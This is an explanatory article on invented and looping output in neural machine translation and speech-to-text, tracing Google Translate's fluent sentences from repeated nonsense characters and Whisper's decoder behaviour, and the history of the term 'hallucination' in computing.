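# Invented and looping output in machine translation and speech-to-text, and the origin of the term "hallucination"

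## How do translation and speech-to-text models produce words?

Machine translation software turns text in one language into text in another. Speech-to-text software, also called automatic speech recognition, turns a recording into a transcript. Both sometimes produce text with no basis in the source, which is the original text or recording. Researchers call such text a hallucination. It tends to be fluent, so readers can miss it. In a related failure, the repetition loop, the output repeats a word or phrase far more often than the source warrants, sometimes until a length limit cuts it off.

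Google Translate produced both invented and looping text in 2017 and 2018, when people typed nonsense into it. Whisper, a speech-to-text model that OpenAI released in 2022, has done the same during silence, noise and pauses. Google Translate takes text and Whisper takes sound, but both use a type of neural network called an encoder-decoder model. The encoder turns the source into numbers, and the decoder writes the output from those numbers.

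### Google's translation system of 2016

In November 2016, Google began replacing Google Translate's phrase-based system, which assembled translations from short stretches of text, with a neural network. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes how the network works.

The network reads and writes tokens called "wordpieces", which are words or parts of words. Both languages share a vocabulary of 8,000 to 32,000 wordpieces. The system keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones. In the headline "Jet makers feud over seat width with big orders at stake", it splits "Jet" into "J" and "et" and "feud" into "fe" and "ud", while the other nine words stay whole. Any string of characters can be split this way, so the system accepts any typed input, including strings that are not words in any language.

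The encoder is a stack of eight long short-term memory (LSTM) layers. An LSTM layer goes through the tokens in order, updating a set of numbers at each one, so its output for the tenth token can reflect the nine before it. The bottom layer processes the sentence in both directions. The top layer outputs a vector, or list of numbers, for each source token. The decoder is another stack of eight LSTM layers, and at each step it outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

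Attention connects the two stacks. Earlier encoder-decoder models compressed the whole source sentence into a single vector of fixed length. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this vector was a bottleneck, and let the decoder search the source sentence again for each word it writes. In Google's version, a small network compares the decoder's latest state with each source vector and gives each vector a score. The system exponentiates the scores, divides each result by the sum of the results to get weights, and gives the decoder the weighted average of the source vectors. When the decoder writes the French for "feud", most of the weight should go to "fe" and "ud". Because the weights always add up to 1, the decoder receives an average of source vectors even when no source token is relevant to the next word,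 and that average isn't useful.

The network learns this from pairs of sentences. One public training set for English to French held 36 million sentence pairs, and the one for English to German held 5 million. Google's in-house collections were 100 to 1,000 times larger. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of each reference translation given its source. During training, the decoder receives the correct preceding tokens at every position instead of its own output. Wu and colleagues point out that the network is therefore never exposed to its own mistakes in training, so it does not learn to handle them.

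### One token at a time

The model assigns a probability to a whole output by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Here x is the source, y is the whole output, T is the number of tokens in it, and y_t is the token at position t. Each factor on the right is the probability of one token given the source and the tokens already written. If a three-token output has factors of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.27. Engineers call this autoregressive decoding because each chosen token becomes part of the input for choosing the next.

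The formula only scores outputs, so the decoder must search for a good one. It cannot try them all, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more outputs of up to 20 tokens than there are atoms in the observable universe, as Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) calculated in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step and never goes back, so it can miss a more probable output. For example, suppose the first token is "The" with probability 0.6 or "A" with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.3 after "The" and 0.9 after "A". Greedy decoding takes "The" and ends up with an output of probability 0.18, although the best output starting with "A" has probability 0.36.

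Beam search instead keeps several partial outputs at once. It extends each one by every possible token, keeps the few results with the highest scores, and repeats. Google's system typically kept 8 to 12. It also corrected the scores for length, because each added token multiplies a translation's probability by a number below 1, which puts longer translations at a disadvantage.

Decoding ends when the decoder selects a special end-of-output token. This token is part of the vocabulary and gets a probability at each step, like any other token. The probabilities at each step add up to 1, so there is always a most probable token, even when all the candidates are poor, and the decoder has no way to select nothing. The output can be empty only if the decoder selects the end token at the first step.

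A translation model seldom returns an empty output, even when its own scores favour one. Stahlberg and Byrne ran a slow search that is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring output on an English-German model over 2,169 test sentences. For 51.8% of them, that output was empty. A model scores an output by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so longer outputs tend to score lower. Twenty tokens at 0.7 each give about 0.0008, so an immediate end token with a probability of only 0.001 scores higher than the full sentence. Yet greedy decoding and a ten-candidate beam search returned no empty translations, because an end token at 0.001 ranks below ordinary words at the first step and is discarded. This helped with the test sentences, which did need translating, but when a source contains nothing to translate, the same procedure can discard the correct, empty output.

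### Whisper

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, built Whisper with the same overall design but used a transformer instead of LSTM layers. In a transformer, attention also carries information between positions within the source and within the text already written. The largest version of Whisper has 32 layers in the encoder and 32 in the decoder.

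Whisper processes sound in 30-second windows. Software turns each window into a spectrogram, a chart of the energy in 80 frequency bands at intervals of 10 milliseconds. The encoder halves that rate and gives the decoder 1,500 vectors to attend to, one for every 20 milliseconds. Before any text, the decoder writes control tokens. One identifies the language or marks the window as having no speech, and another sets the task, since the same model can transcribe speech or translate it into English. The text follows, with or without time stamps, and then an end token. For longer recordings, the predicted time stamps determine how far the window moves, and the decoder can also use the text it wrote for the previous window as input.

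The training data are 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, with transcripts. Of these, 117,000 hours are in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 hours pair foreign speech with English text. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) explains that "weak supervision" in the paper's title means nobody guarantees that these transcripts are accurate. OpenAI removed transcripts that looked like the work of other speech recognisers and recordings whose language did not match their text. It also inspected the sources with the highest error rates and found many transcripts that were incomplete or misaligned with the audio. It kept a reduced share of the windows without speech so that the model would learn to recognise them.

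### A language model with a source attached

A language model predicts the next token from the tokens before it, which is what the formula above describes once x is removed. Radford and colleagues accordingly call Whisper's decoder an "audio-conditional language model".

Speech engineers have long treated this as a practical fact about their systems. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Internal Language Model Estimation Through Explicit Context Vector Learning*, start from the observation that a recogniser of this type picks up an internal language model from its training transcripts, whether or not anyone wants it to. There is a common way to isolate it, which *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2022) describes: replace everything the encoder sends with zeros and let the decoder run. It goes on predicting tokens from the previous ones, much as a language model would.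 (The estimate becomes unreliable when the speech differs from the training material, so the zeros are a rough instrument.)

The effect of this internal model was visible in early versions of Whisper, which tended to write plausible but almost always wrong names for the people speaking. Many web transcripts name the speaker, so a name was likely to come next, although 30 seconds of audio rarely reveal the speaker's name. Brief further training on transcripts without such names removed the behaviour.

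Training, rather than the formula, determines how much the decoder draws on the source and how much on its own earlier words. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) measured the two contributions in translation models and found that models with more training data relied more on the source. But a decoder that must pick some token, and has good estimates of which tokens usually follow which, can produce well-formed text even from an uninformative source. *Electric sheep*, an April 2017 post on the blog Language Log, made a similar point to explain Google Translate's output for typed nonsense.

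### Recognisers that label slices of sound

Not every speech recogniser has a decoder of this kind. Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, describe a model from Facebook AI that produces one vector for about every 20 milliseconds of sound. A single layer on top of the network then gives each slice a label: a letter, a word boundary, or a "blank" that stands for no output. The method is connectionist temporal classification, or CTC. To get the transcript, the software merges runs of the same label and deletes the blanks, so that the sequence c, c, blank, a, a, t, blank becomes "cat". In the notation of *Self-Speculative Decoding for LLM-based ASR with CTC Encoder Drafts* (2026),

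$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{a \,\to\, y} \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(a_t \mid h_t)$$

where h_t is the encoder's vector for slice t, a_t is the label of that slice, and the sum runs over every labelling a that collapses to the text y.

The right-hand side does not include the earlier output. T now counts slices of audio, so the length of the recording limits the length of the transcript. Ten seconds of sound produce about 490 labels, so their transcript cannot be longer than about 490 characters. The model can label a silent slice as blank, which adds nothing to the transcript, and a wrong label in one slice does not become input to the next.

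*From Neurons to Conversation* (2026) notes that CTC treats the labels as independent of one another given the encoder's output, which limits how well it captures relationships between distant words. Engineers therefore often add a separate language model. Autoregressive decoders produce more coherent text and rely more on patterns learned in training. The two designs also fail differently when stretches of the audio are missing. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026), wav2vec 2.0 without a language model produced phonetic garble, while Whisper fell into loops.

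Transducers are speech recognisers that move along the audio much as CTC models do but, unlike CTC models, take their earlier output into account. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) reports that these two designs dominate commercial speech recognition, while research on invented transcripts has mostly examined encoder-decoder models.

### Word error rate

Researchers usually compare speech-to-text models by word error rate. They line up the output with a correct transcript, count the words that were substituted, deleted and inserted, and divide the total by the number of words in the correct transcript. For example, if the correct transcript is "please bring the blue folder to the meeting on Friday" and the output is "please bring the blue folders to meeting on this Friday", the output has one substitution ("folders"), one deletion (the second "the") and one insertion ("this").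 That is three errors over ten words, a word error rate of 30%.

The measure ranks systems well on ordinary mistakes. Radford and colleagues reported that Whisper and a wav2vec 2.0 model tied at 2.7% on clean audiobook recordings, but across thirteen other English test sets Whisper averaged 12.8% and wav2vec 2.0 averaged 29.3%. They suspect that Whisper's strong decoder explains part of the gap, though the two models also had very different training data. In a newer comparison, *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026), the CTC models did better, with a median character error rate (the same measure applied to letters) of 12.0, against 14.8 for encoder-decoder models. Again, the decoder was not the only difference, since the CTC models also covered more languages.

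Word error rate does not distinguish between kinds of mistake. The output "please bring the blue folder to the meeting on Friday and come alone" also scores 30%, with three insertions, but it contains an instruction that nobody gave, while the other transcript is only sloppy. Two outputs in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) show how little the score separates such cases. A small Whisper model turned "hungry action hippos fruit" into "Humm reaction in hippos fruit?", which scores 75% and is plain mishearing. A large one turned "ripped ocean jumper" into "Thank you.", which scores 100% and has nothing to do with the recording.

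Averaging errors over many recordings makes invented output even harder to notice. Suppose a system transcribes 1,000 recordings of ten words each and makes 500 ordinary errors, a rate of 5%. If ten invented words replaced one of its correct transcripts, the total would rise to 510 errors and the rate to 5.1%, a change that someone who saw only the average would take for noise.

Measurements on real systems support this. *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) trained recognisers on data with mismatched transcripts to provoke hallucination. One recogniser's error rate was within two percentage points of a normally trained model's in all four comparisons, and lower in one (6.99% against 7.27%). Another kind of mismatch, however, more than doubled the error rate. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people mark the invented words in the output of seven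 current models on recordings of company earnings calls. The error rates of transcripts with and without invented words overlapped heavily, and some transcripts with hallucinations had a word error rate as low as 6.25%, equivalent to one wrong word in sixteen.

The measure is undefined for a recording that contains only silence or noise. The correct transcript has no words, so the number of words the model writes would be divided by zero.

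## What did Google Translate make of nonsense?

Google moved Google Translate to the neural system in stages. An update on 15 November 2016 covered translation between English and eight other languages. The Next Web's *Google Translate now fares better with whole sentences* (2016) listed them as French, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Turkish. They made up over 35% of the service's queries, according to Android Authority's *Google Translate rolls out better text translations in eight languages* (2016). Google added more languages later.

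By April 2017, people were typing nonsense into the new system for fun. Business Insider's *4 times Google Translate totally dropped the ball* describes a video, watched nearly 4 million times, in which a user enters the same two Japanese characters over and over. The English output starts with "return" and later includes "regret", "eco-production", "Eiffel Tower" and, several times, "decearing egg".

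### Repeated characters, April 2017

Mark Liberman, a linguist who writes for Language Log, tried several strings of this kind and published long lists of the results there. The first post, *What a tangled web they weave*, went up on 15 April. One of its strings is ュース (roughly "yūsu"), which isn't a word but is the ending of the Japanese words for "juice" (ジュース) and "news" (ニュース). The first two outputs were "Juice" and "News". More copies of the string gave syllables such as "Yu Susui Suu Suu Su", and still more gave normal English, such as "It is a good thing to see and do."

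Another string, ャス, produced loops. As the input grew, the output went from syllables ("Chasus") to sentences, and then to "This is a series of photographs of a series of photographs". Four inputs in a row gave that line, and the next added another "of a series of photographs" to it. A Korean string gave "I am a citizen, a citizen, a citizen", repeating "a citizen" to the end of the output. Making this string longer could break the loop. One input gave a complete sentence about having a lot of people in your life, but the next gave "I am a citizen" over and over.

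The next day, in Language Log's *A long short-term memory of Gertrude Stein*, Liberman repeated a pair of Thai vowel signs, ไๅ, that mean nothing together. The English changed at some lengths and stayed the same at others:

| Copies of ไๅ | English output |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | What |
| 3–5 | Are you |
| 6 | That's it |
| 7–9 | This is it. |
| 10–17 | This is how it is |
| 18–24 | This is how it is supposed to be. |
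| 25 | This is how it is made to be. |
| 26 | This is how it will be made to be. |

After that, the sentences grew longer and stopped being grammatical. The last one ends "as it was that did not have been made to be".

Geoff Pullum, another linguist on the blog, asked Liberman for an explanation. He thought most people imagine that Google Translate makes the mistakes a human translator makes, such as picking the wrong sense of a word from a dictionary. In his view, a system that gives one sentence for 18 to 24 copies of a string and another for 25 was doing something entirely different.

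Liberman replied on 18 April in the Language Log post "Electric sheep". He pointed to experiments by Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, who had trained LSTM networks to continue text with no source to translate. A network trained on Shakespeare produced speeches for invented scenes, and one trained on Wikipedia produced encyclopedia entries about events that never happened. Google's system was far larger and worked with wordpieces instead of letters, but its decoder also took its own output as input. Liberman concluded that Google's system could turn meaningless input into complex text that resembled its training material.

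Readers got similar results from Cyrillic, Hebrew and other Japanese strings. One reader repeated おけ, a real word for a bucket or barrel, and noticed that no output contained the correct translation. Another found that translating into German, French or Finnish mostly returned the input unchanged.

### Follow-ups, October 2017 to June 2018

Google Translate was still doing this in October 2017. Language Log's *You need to know something*, posted that month, shows single hiragana (characters of a Japanese syllabary), each typed repeatedly, producing lines such as "I feel a strange feeling" and "Stay free to leave". A reader entered a long run of "nonono" as Spanish and got "I do not know what to do", followed by "I do not know" four times.

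Language Log's *Easy going crazy* (February 2018) tested Google Translate with repeated copies of the hiragana ぬ ("nu"). Forty-three copies produced "It is an ancient ruin of ancient Egyptian citrus fruit." Slightly longer inputs produced text about a boutique hotel in the south-east of Budapest and then "This is the perfect place to relax." A reader who put spaces between the characters got different outputs.

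Google Translate also invented output for nonsense that didn't repeat a syllable. Another reader took a real English sentence, deleted consonants at random until it meant nothing, and asked for French and German translations. The French output was a grammatical sentence with a correct subjunctive, and the German output described an oasis of peace and relaxation.

By June, at least one example that had circulated on YouTube no longer worked. In Language Log's *More Google Translate hallucinations on YouTube* (2018), Liberman thought continued training had changed the outputs, and saw no sign that Google had begun to detect nonsense. A reader's comment on the post supports him, since Google Translate still turned two-letter fragments such as "Ka pi li ar ai" into sentences about a person arrested for being a liar.

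### "dog" and "ag", July 2018

The outputs made the news in July 2018, when Jon Christian wrote about them for Motherboard, Vice's technology site. A user who typed "dog" 19 times and set the source language to Maori got an English text that began "Doomsday Clock is three minutes at twelve" and went on to mention signs that the world was "increasingly approaching the end times and Jesus' return". Newshub's *Google Translate turns te reo Māori into apocalyptic warning* (2018) gave the number as 18. Either count may have worked, since adding or removing one repetition often left the output unchanged.

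Repeating "ag" with the language set to Somali produced phrases about the "sons of Gershon", the "name of the LORD" and cubits. Motherboard traced a mention of a hundred cubits to Exodus 27:18 and the sons of Gershon to verses including Numbers 3:18. But the text didn't copy the Bible exactly. In one output, printed in Christian Today's *Can the Google Ghost predict the Second Coming?*, there are 150,000 sons of Gershon, while the figure in Numbers 3:22 is 7,500.

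Neither string is Maori or Somali, so those languages were only labels for the input. The user could choose the language or leave it to automatic detection, which labelled "ag" as Irish, according to 9to5Google's *Google’s neural networks are translating gibberish into vaguely coherent passages*.

Google spokesman Justin Burr told Motherboard that the output was "a function of inputting nonsense into the system". After Motherboard sent Google an example, the translation disappeared. Christian Today found that the Somali example had changed too, and that 21 copies of "ag" now gave "He is at a haunt acting at a glance." This sentence was also invented, so Google's system was still not rejecting the input.

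Other nonsense strings also continued to produce invented sentences. In Language Log's *Today's Google Translate poetry* (November 2018), Liberman repeated five random hiragana, あっぉぉを. Google Translate turned five copies into "We will send out a certain number of employees", and seven into a sentence that added "and one million yen". A reader entered the same characters into Microsoft's Bing translator, which also used a neural network. Bing's output was vaguer, mostly variations on "There was a" and "I was there" with trailing dots. The reader called these hallucinations "a lot tamer than Google's". Bing's output was still not a translation, and one string is too little evidence to rank the two services.

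These examples show that the failure existed and that many languages and character strings could trigger it, but not how often it happened. People posted the outputs they found funny or eerie, and nobody counted the strings that produced nothing interesting, though some readers mention them. One reader, for example, repeated single syllables in English and got nothing worth reporting. Retraining also changed the outputs, so later readers could not always check earlier claims.

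### Input far from the training data

Alexander Rush, an assistant professor at Harvard who worked on machine translation, told Motherboard that the switch to neural translation was the likely cause. A translation model is trained on examples that nearly all look like human language, and it learns to produce text that does too. If the input is very different from those examples, which engineers call out-of-distribution, Rush said the best translation the model can find will be "something still fluent, but not at all connected to the input".

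In the comments on the February 2018 post, a reader described testing Google Translate on repeated copies of the hiragana ふ ("fu"), a way of writing laughter in Japanese. It correctly gave "hehehuhuhuhu" or similar for up to 20 copies, but with 21 the output became "It's a 5-minute walk from the center of Hua Hin." Short runs of written laughter are common and very long ones are presumably rare, so this result fits the explanation that the model did well only where it had examples.

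Business Insider also described a case from Language Log in which the input was unusual but meaningful. Given a list of 30 countries, Google Translate left out ten, wrote Honduras four times, and wrote Guatemala and the United States twice each. Liberman later cited the country lists as a sign that the same kind of failure could occur with normal-looking input. However, distance from the training data can explain almost any error after the fact if nobody has measured it, and controlled experiments test that explanation better than these examples do.

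### Little data, and religious data

Sean Colbath, a senior scientist at BBN Technologies who was speaking for himself, offered Motherboard a more specific explanation. Somali, Hawaiian and Maori, which gave the strangest results, have much less translated text than English or Chinese. Google might have filled the gap with the Bible, which exists in many languages. Given nonsense, the model might then produce a piece of its training text.

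Scarce data cannot be the whole cause, because Google Translate invented sentences as readily with Japanese and Korean as with Maori. The subject matter varied between languages. Repeated "ing", translated from English to Chinese, gave a sentence about organic acids that reads like a patent. Repeated "ü", detected as Estonian, gave "[edit] Noun" and "[edit] Etymology", which look like the section links on Wikipedia or Wiktionary. This suggests that the training text for each pair of languages shaped what the model invented.

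A reader of the November 2018 post ran what amounts to a small experiment on this. The reader kept one nonsense string, "A ae aei aeio aeiou" repeated seven times, and changed only the source language. The English outputs included the following, here shortened:

| Source language selected | English output |
|---|---|
| Georgian, Malayalam | "And it came to pass, that he sent to the king of Israel" |
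| Portuguese | "the date of entry into force of this Regulation" |
| Hindi, Marathi, Punjabi | "If you have any questions" |
| Hawaiian, Igbo, Maori, Samoan, Yoruba | "And yes, yes, yes, yes" |
| Azerbaijani, Kazakh, Uzbek | a string of Japanese characters |

The input was the same each time, so the selected language must account for the differences. The biblical line and the regulation would make sense if the Georgian and Malayalam data included a lot of Bible translations and the Portuguese data a lot of European Union law. Maori gave no scripture this time, so even where religious text was available, it did not appear for every string. Maori is spoken on the other side of the world from Igbo and Yoruba, yet all three gave identical outputs, which suggests that Google had combined some languages in one model. If so, someone who selected Maori could get text that the model had learned from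 another language's data.

Burr declined to tell Motherboard whether Google trained on religious texts, but Google confirmed it six months later. In *Google's head of translation on fighting bias in language*, a January 2019 interview in The Verge, Macduff Hughes, who ran Google Translate, said that the usual cause of the religious output was a large amount of religious text in the training data. Google trained each language pair on whatever it could find on the web, and for some languages the first translated material it found was the Bible. Hughes said that the model, when given gibberish, tends to produce something common in the target-language half of its training data, so training on legal documents would have produced legalese instead.

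Hughes was describing the usual case and did not trace any particular output to its source. The "dog" text could not have come from the Bible alone, because the Doomsday Clock is a modern symbol of the risk of global catastrophe. Modern religious writing is a more likely source for that line, and a lot of it exists in translation. *Modeling the Sacred* (Hutchinson, 2024) describes a collection of about 100,000 sentences in each of 300 languages from the Jehovah's Witnesses website, mostly from their magazines.

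Hutchinson, a researcher at Google, also explains why developers use such texts. The Bible exists in over 2,000 languages, the translations are careful, and its numbered verses make it easy to match sentences across languages. He reports that an audit of an early version of MADLAD-400, a large multilingual dataset from the web, found significant amounts of Bible text in 141 of its 498 languages and of Jehovah's Witnesses text in 37. The audit shows how common religious text is on the web in smaller languages, but the dataset dates from 2023, so it cannot show what Google Translate was trained on in 2018.

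Another translation model produced religious content from an ordinary sentence. In the GDELT Project's *Experiments With Machine Translation*, it turned Marathi text about the United Nations human rights office in Colombia into English about children who now served at a branch office of the Jehovah's Witnesses in the United States.

### Private messages and tampering

Users of a Reddit forum called TranslateGate speculated that the strange sentences came from people's emails or private messages. Burr denied this, saying that Google Translate learned from translations on the web and had no access to private messages. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data to verify Google's claim, but none of the published outputs had to come from private messages. Hughes mentioned that slang from gaming forums sometimes got into translations, so even chatty output could come from public pages.

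Motherboard also considered tampering by disgruntled employees or by users who abused the "Suggest an edit" button, which let people submit better translations. The NZ Herald recalled a possible precedent in which variations on the filler text "lorem ipsum" came out as phrases about China and NATO, apparently because someone had manipulated Google Translate to plant a clue for a game at a hacker convention. Rush thought Google's quality filters would probably catch such tampering. Tampering also explains the 2017 outputs poorly, since someone would have had to plant a different sentence for each number of repetitions in many scripts.

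### Did the system still maximise probabilities?

In the comments under "Electric sheep", a reader described the output for nonsense as the model's most probable translation, even if the model gave it a very low probability of being correct. Liberman objected that earlier systems had estimated which translation was most probable, however badly, but neural systems were no longer presented as calculating or maximising probabilities. He said they only mapped inputs to outputs through a complex network.

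Google's own description of the system from 2016 contradicts him. The standard training that Wu and colleagues describe maximises the sum of the log-probabilities that the network gives to the reference translations. An optional second stage also rewards the network for outputs that share more word sequences with the reference, but it keeps the first objective as part of the mixture. Decoding also depends on probabilities, because the beam search looks for the output y with the highest score for the source x:

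$$s(y, x) = \frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{lp(y)} + cp(x, y)$$

The first term is the log-probability of the output, divided by a correction for length, lp(y). The second is a coverage penalty, which lowers the score when the output leaves parts of the source without attention:

$$cp(x, y) = \beta \sum_{i=1}^{|x|} \log\left(\min\left(\sum_{j=1}^{|y|} p_{i,j},\; 1\right)\right)$$

Here |x| and |y| are the numbers of tokens in the source and the output, p_{i,j} is the attention weight on source token i when the decoder writes output token j, and the constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The system therefore uses beam search to approximately maximise a probability with two adjustments.

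The coverage penalty may help explain why longer nonsense tended to give longer sentences. The attention weights for each output token add up to 1, so an output of five tokens has a total weight of 5 to spread over the source. If the source has 20 tokens and the attention is even, each source token receives 0.25. With β at 0.2, one of the best settings in Google's tests, the penalty is 0.2 × 20 × log 0.25, or about −5.5. An output of 20 tokens with even attention has no penalty. In ordinary translation, the penalty discourages the system from skipping words. For 20 copies of a meaningless syllable, it favours a longer output even though there is nothing more to translate. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation on Liberman's strings, and the penalty does not explain why the outputs were fluent.

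Part of Liberman's objection still holds. A network that has learned from real sentence pairs will assign a probability to a translation of 18 copies of ไๅ, but there is little reason to trust that number. The published procedure also sets no minimum score for a translation, so the user still gets the best of many bad candidates.

### Google Translate since 2018

Liberman thought the problem was easy to avoid. In October 2017 he noted that programs for analysing user feedback were already good at recognising "keyboard banging", and suggested that a translation system could tell the user that the input looked like repeated or random characters, or just spell out the characters in the target alphabet. In the 2019 interview, Hughes said that Google was working to stop nonsensical input from producing sensible-looking output, but he did not say how.

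The evidence for what happened afterwards is weaker. *Translategate*, a personal post on longform.social, follows the outputs from 2018 to 2025 and expresses puzzlement that they still occurred after large language models spread in 2023. It also discusses a Reddit user's theory that bad user contributions had contaminated the system. If the observation is right, newer models did not end the failure, but one person's examples have the same weaknesses as the earlier ones. A fair comparison would need the same strings, entered in the same language pairs, before and after Google changed the model.

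## Where does the word "hallucination" come from?

Researchers had used "hallucination" for what software does with text and images since at least 1982, 35 years before Liberman's first post, so the term did not come from Google Translate's strange sentences. They meant several different things by it, and some meant it as praise.

The English word is much older. Grammarphobia's *Can a chatbot hallucinate?* traces it to the Latin *alucinari*, to wander in mind or talk idly. In the 16th century, to hallucinate meant to be mistaken. The medical sense, perceiving an object that isn't there, appeared in the mid-17th century, when the physician Thomas Browne used the noun for faulty vision.

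### A program that found what it expected

In his University of Cambridge thesis of December 1982, *Automatic summarising of English texts*, Tait presented a summarising program called Scrabble and used the word "hallucination" to criticise an older program, FRUMP, which came out of Yale in 1979. *Why “Hallucination”?* (Pearson, 2024), a history of the term, quotes the passage, where Tait called the problem "the hallucination of matches". FRUMP in effect treated its input as a text "which fits its expectations, regardless of what the input text actually says".

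FRUMP's programmers supplied its expectations. Tait's *Topic Identification Techniques for Predictive Language Analysers*, a conference paper on the Scrabble program, explains that such programs check whether a text follows one of a set of patterns specified in advance. If a program selects the wrong pattern, it can produce a tidy summary of events that the text does not describe.

Scrabble reduced this risk by starting with several candidate topics and discarding those that fitted badly. In Tait's example, a three-sentence story, Jack takes a can of tuna off a shelf, puts it in his basket, pays and goes home. The word "tuna" is linked to food, so Scrabble loads its predictions for eating in a restaurant, shopping at a supermarket and cooking in a kitchen. After each sentence, it drops any topic that has missed more of the story than it has predicted. It drops the restaurant after the first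 sentence, because taking a can off a shelf isn't part of eating in a restaurant. It keeps the kitchen when Jack puts the can in his basket, because that topic has one success and one failure, but drops it when he pays.

Tait also complained that FRUMP gave no sign of having had difficulty. He thought it would probably be better for a program to produce no analysis and report that it could not process the text. In 2017, Liberman suggested much the same for Google Translate.

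### Fingerprints and faces

Mjolsness (1986) used the word "hallucination" in *Neural Networks, Pattern Recognition, and Fingerprint Hallucination* for something he wanted a network to do. According to the thesis's title page, he submitted it to Caltech on 2 September 1985 for a degree in 1986, which is why some histories date it to 1985 and others to 1986.

Computers match fingerprints mainly by the points where ridges branch or end. Sweat pores leave holes in the ridges, and stray marks bridge the gaps between them, so a raw image has many false branches and endings. Mjolsness wanted a neural network that would take a noisy print and return a clean one. In the simplest version of such a network, each unit has a value of +1 or −1, and the network updates unit i by the rule

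$$s_i' = \mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_j T_{ij}\, s_j - h_i\right)$$

Here s_j is the current value of unit j, T_ij is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i, and h_i is a threshold. The function sgn gives +1 if the quantity in brackets is zero or more and −1 otherwise. With suitable connections, repeated updates bring the network to a pattern that no longer changes. The designer has to choose connections so that these stable patterns all look like clean fingerprints.

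Mjolsness planned to do this in two stages. He would first make the network produce plausible, clean, fingerprint-like patterns from random input. He called this "hallucination", and it would give the network the right "vocabulary" of outputs. He would then adjust the network so that a real print led to a clean pattern close to it. The first stage produced stripes of various widths, and the second worked on one-dimensional slices of prints, but he did not achieve a satisfactory two-dimensional network.

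A translation decoder that writes good English from a meaningless source resembles Mjolsness's network after the first stage. Its outputs have the right form, but the input does not determine their content. Mjolsness did not mean "hallucination" as a claim about minds, and he warned that any resemblance between his type of network and real neurons was "a historical coincidence".

Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade also used the word without meaning it as a criticism in *Hallucinating Faces*, which they wrote in 1999 and presented at a conference on face and gesture recognition in 2000. Their algorithm enlarged small, blurred pictures of faces and filled in the missing detail from what faces generally look like. They wrote that the extra pixels "are, in effect, hallucinated". Every enlarged picture was a hallucination in this sense, including the good ones. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024),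 in *AI Hallucinations*, a review of how researchers define the term, note that people in computer vision regarded this kind of hallucination as an asset. The task is still called "face hallucination".

Some histories of the term begin with this work. *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP* (Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues, 2024) gives Baker and Kanade's 2000 paper as the earliest documented use, although Tait and Mjolsness had both used the term earlier. According to Prospect's *Why I am glad artificial intelligence “hallucinates”*, the term first caught on in models of biological neurons in the 1970s. Confirming this would require a publication from that decade, and the oldest use Pearson had seen cited was Tait's.

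Pearson found no citation of Mjolsness in Baker and Kanade's 1999 paper either, although the two approaches are similar. He concludes that computer scientists coined the word more than once, with separate lines of use for text and images.

### Words without a source word

Machine translation researchers were using the word "hallucination" before the field adopted neural networks. *HMM Word and Phrase Alignment for Statistical Machine Translation* (Deng and Byrne, 2005) is about the statistical methods that Google and others used before 2016. To learn from pairs of sentences, these systems had to work out which words in the translation came from which words in the source.

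Some words in a good translation come from no source word. For example, the French "je ne fume pas" becomes "I do not smoke" in English, and "do" has no French counterpart. Deng and Byrne divided the translation into phrases and gave each phrase k a variable h_k with a value of 0 or 1, which determines its origin x_k:

$$x_k = \begin{cases} e_{a_k} & \text{if } h_k = 1 \\ \text{NULL} & \text{if } h_k = 0 \end{cases}$$

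Here e is the source sentence, a_k is the position of the source word that phrase k translates, and NULL is an imaginary source word assigned to phrases that translate no real one. They called the series of zeros and ones a "hallucination sequence". The probability of a zero was the same for every phrase.

Some accounts cite the 2008 journal version of this work as an early description of a failure in machine translation. In the 2005 paper, the hallucination sequence is only the part of the model that tracks inserted phrases. Deng and Byrne used the model to align existing translations, so the "hallucinated" words were words the translators had written, often correctly. The literal meaning, target words with no source, is still close to the later one.

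### Karpathy, Liberman and Google

In May 2015, Andrej Karpathy published the essay on LSTM networks that Liberman later cited in "Electric sheep". Karpathy wrote that his network could "hallucinate" text, including web addresses that looked real but did not exist. The network had no source to depart from, so "hallucinate" here meant making things up. The word was also popular outside research that year because of DeepDream, a Google program that filled photographs with psychedelic shapes. According to Undark's *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting* (2023), every article about DeepDream used the word.

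Ben Zimmer, who writes about language for The Wall Street Journal, begins his account of the term with Karpathy's essay and says Google researchers picked it up in 2018. Pearson shows that the essay cannot be the origin. The essay may still have brought the word to neural translation, and Liberman's posts give some support for this. New Savanna's blog post *Google Translate and the Wondrous Limits of Deep Learning (AI)* (23 April 2017) discusses the outputs for repeated characters and credits the word "hallucinated" to Liberman. Liberman had written about Karpathy's essay only days before, so he could have taken the word from there, though it is also an obvious word for such sentences.

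Other researchers described the same failure that year without calling it "hallucination". Maleki and colleagues quote a 2017 paper by Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles, who observed that neural translation systems often produced output that was fluent but "entirely unrelated to the input".

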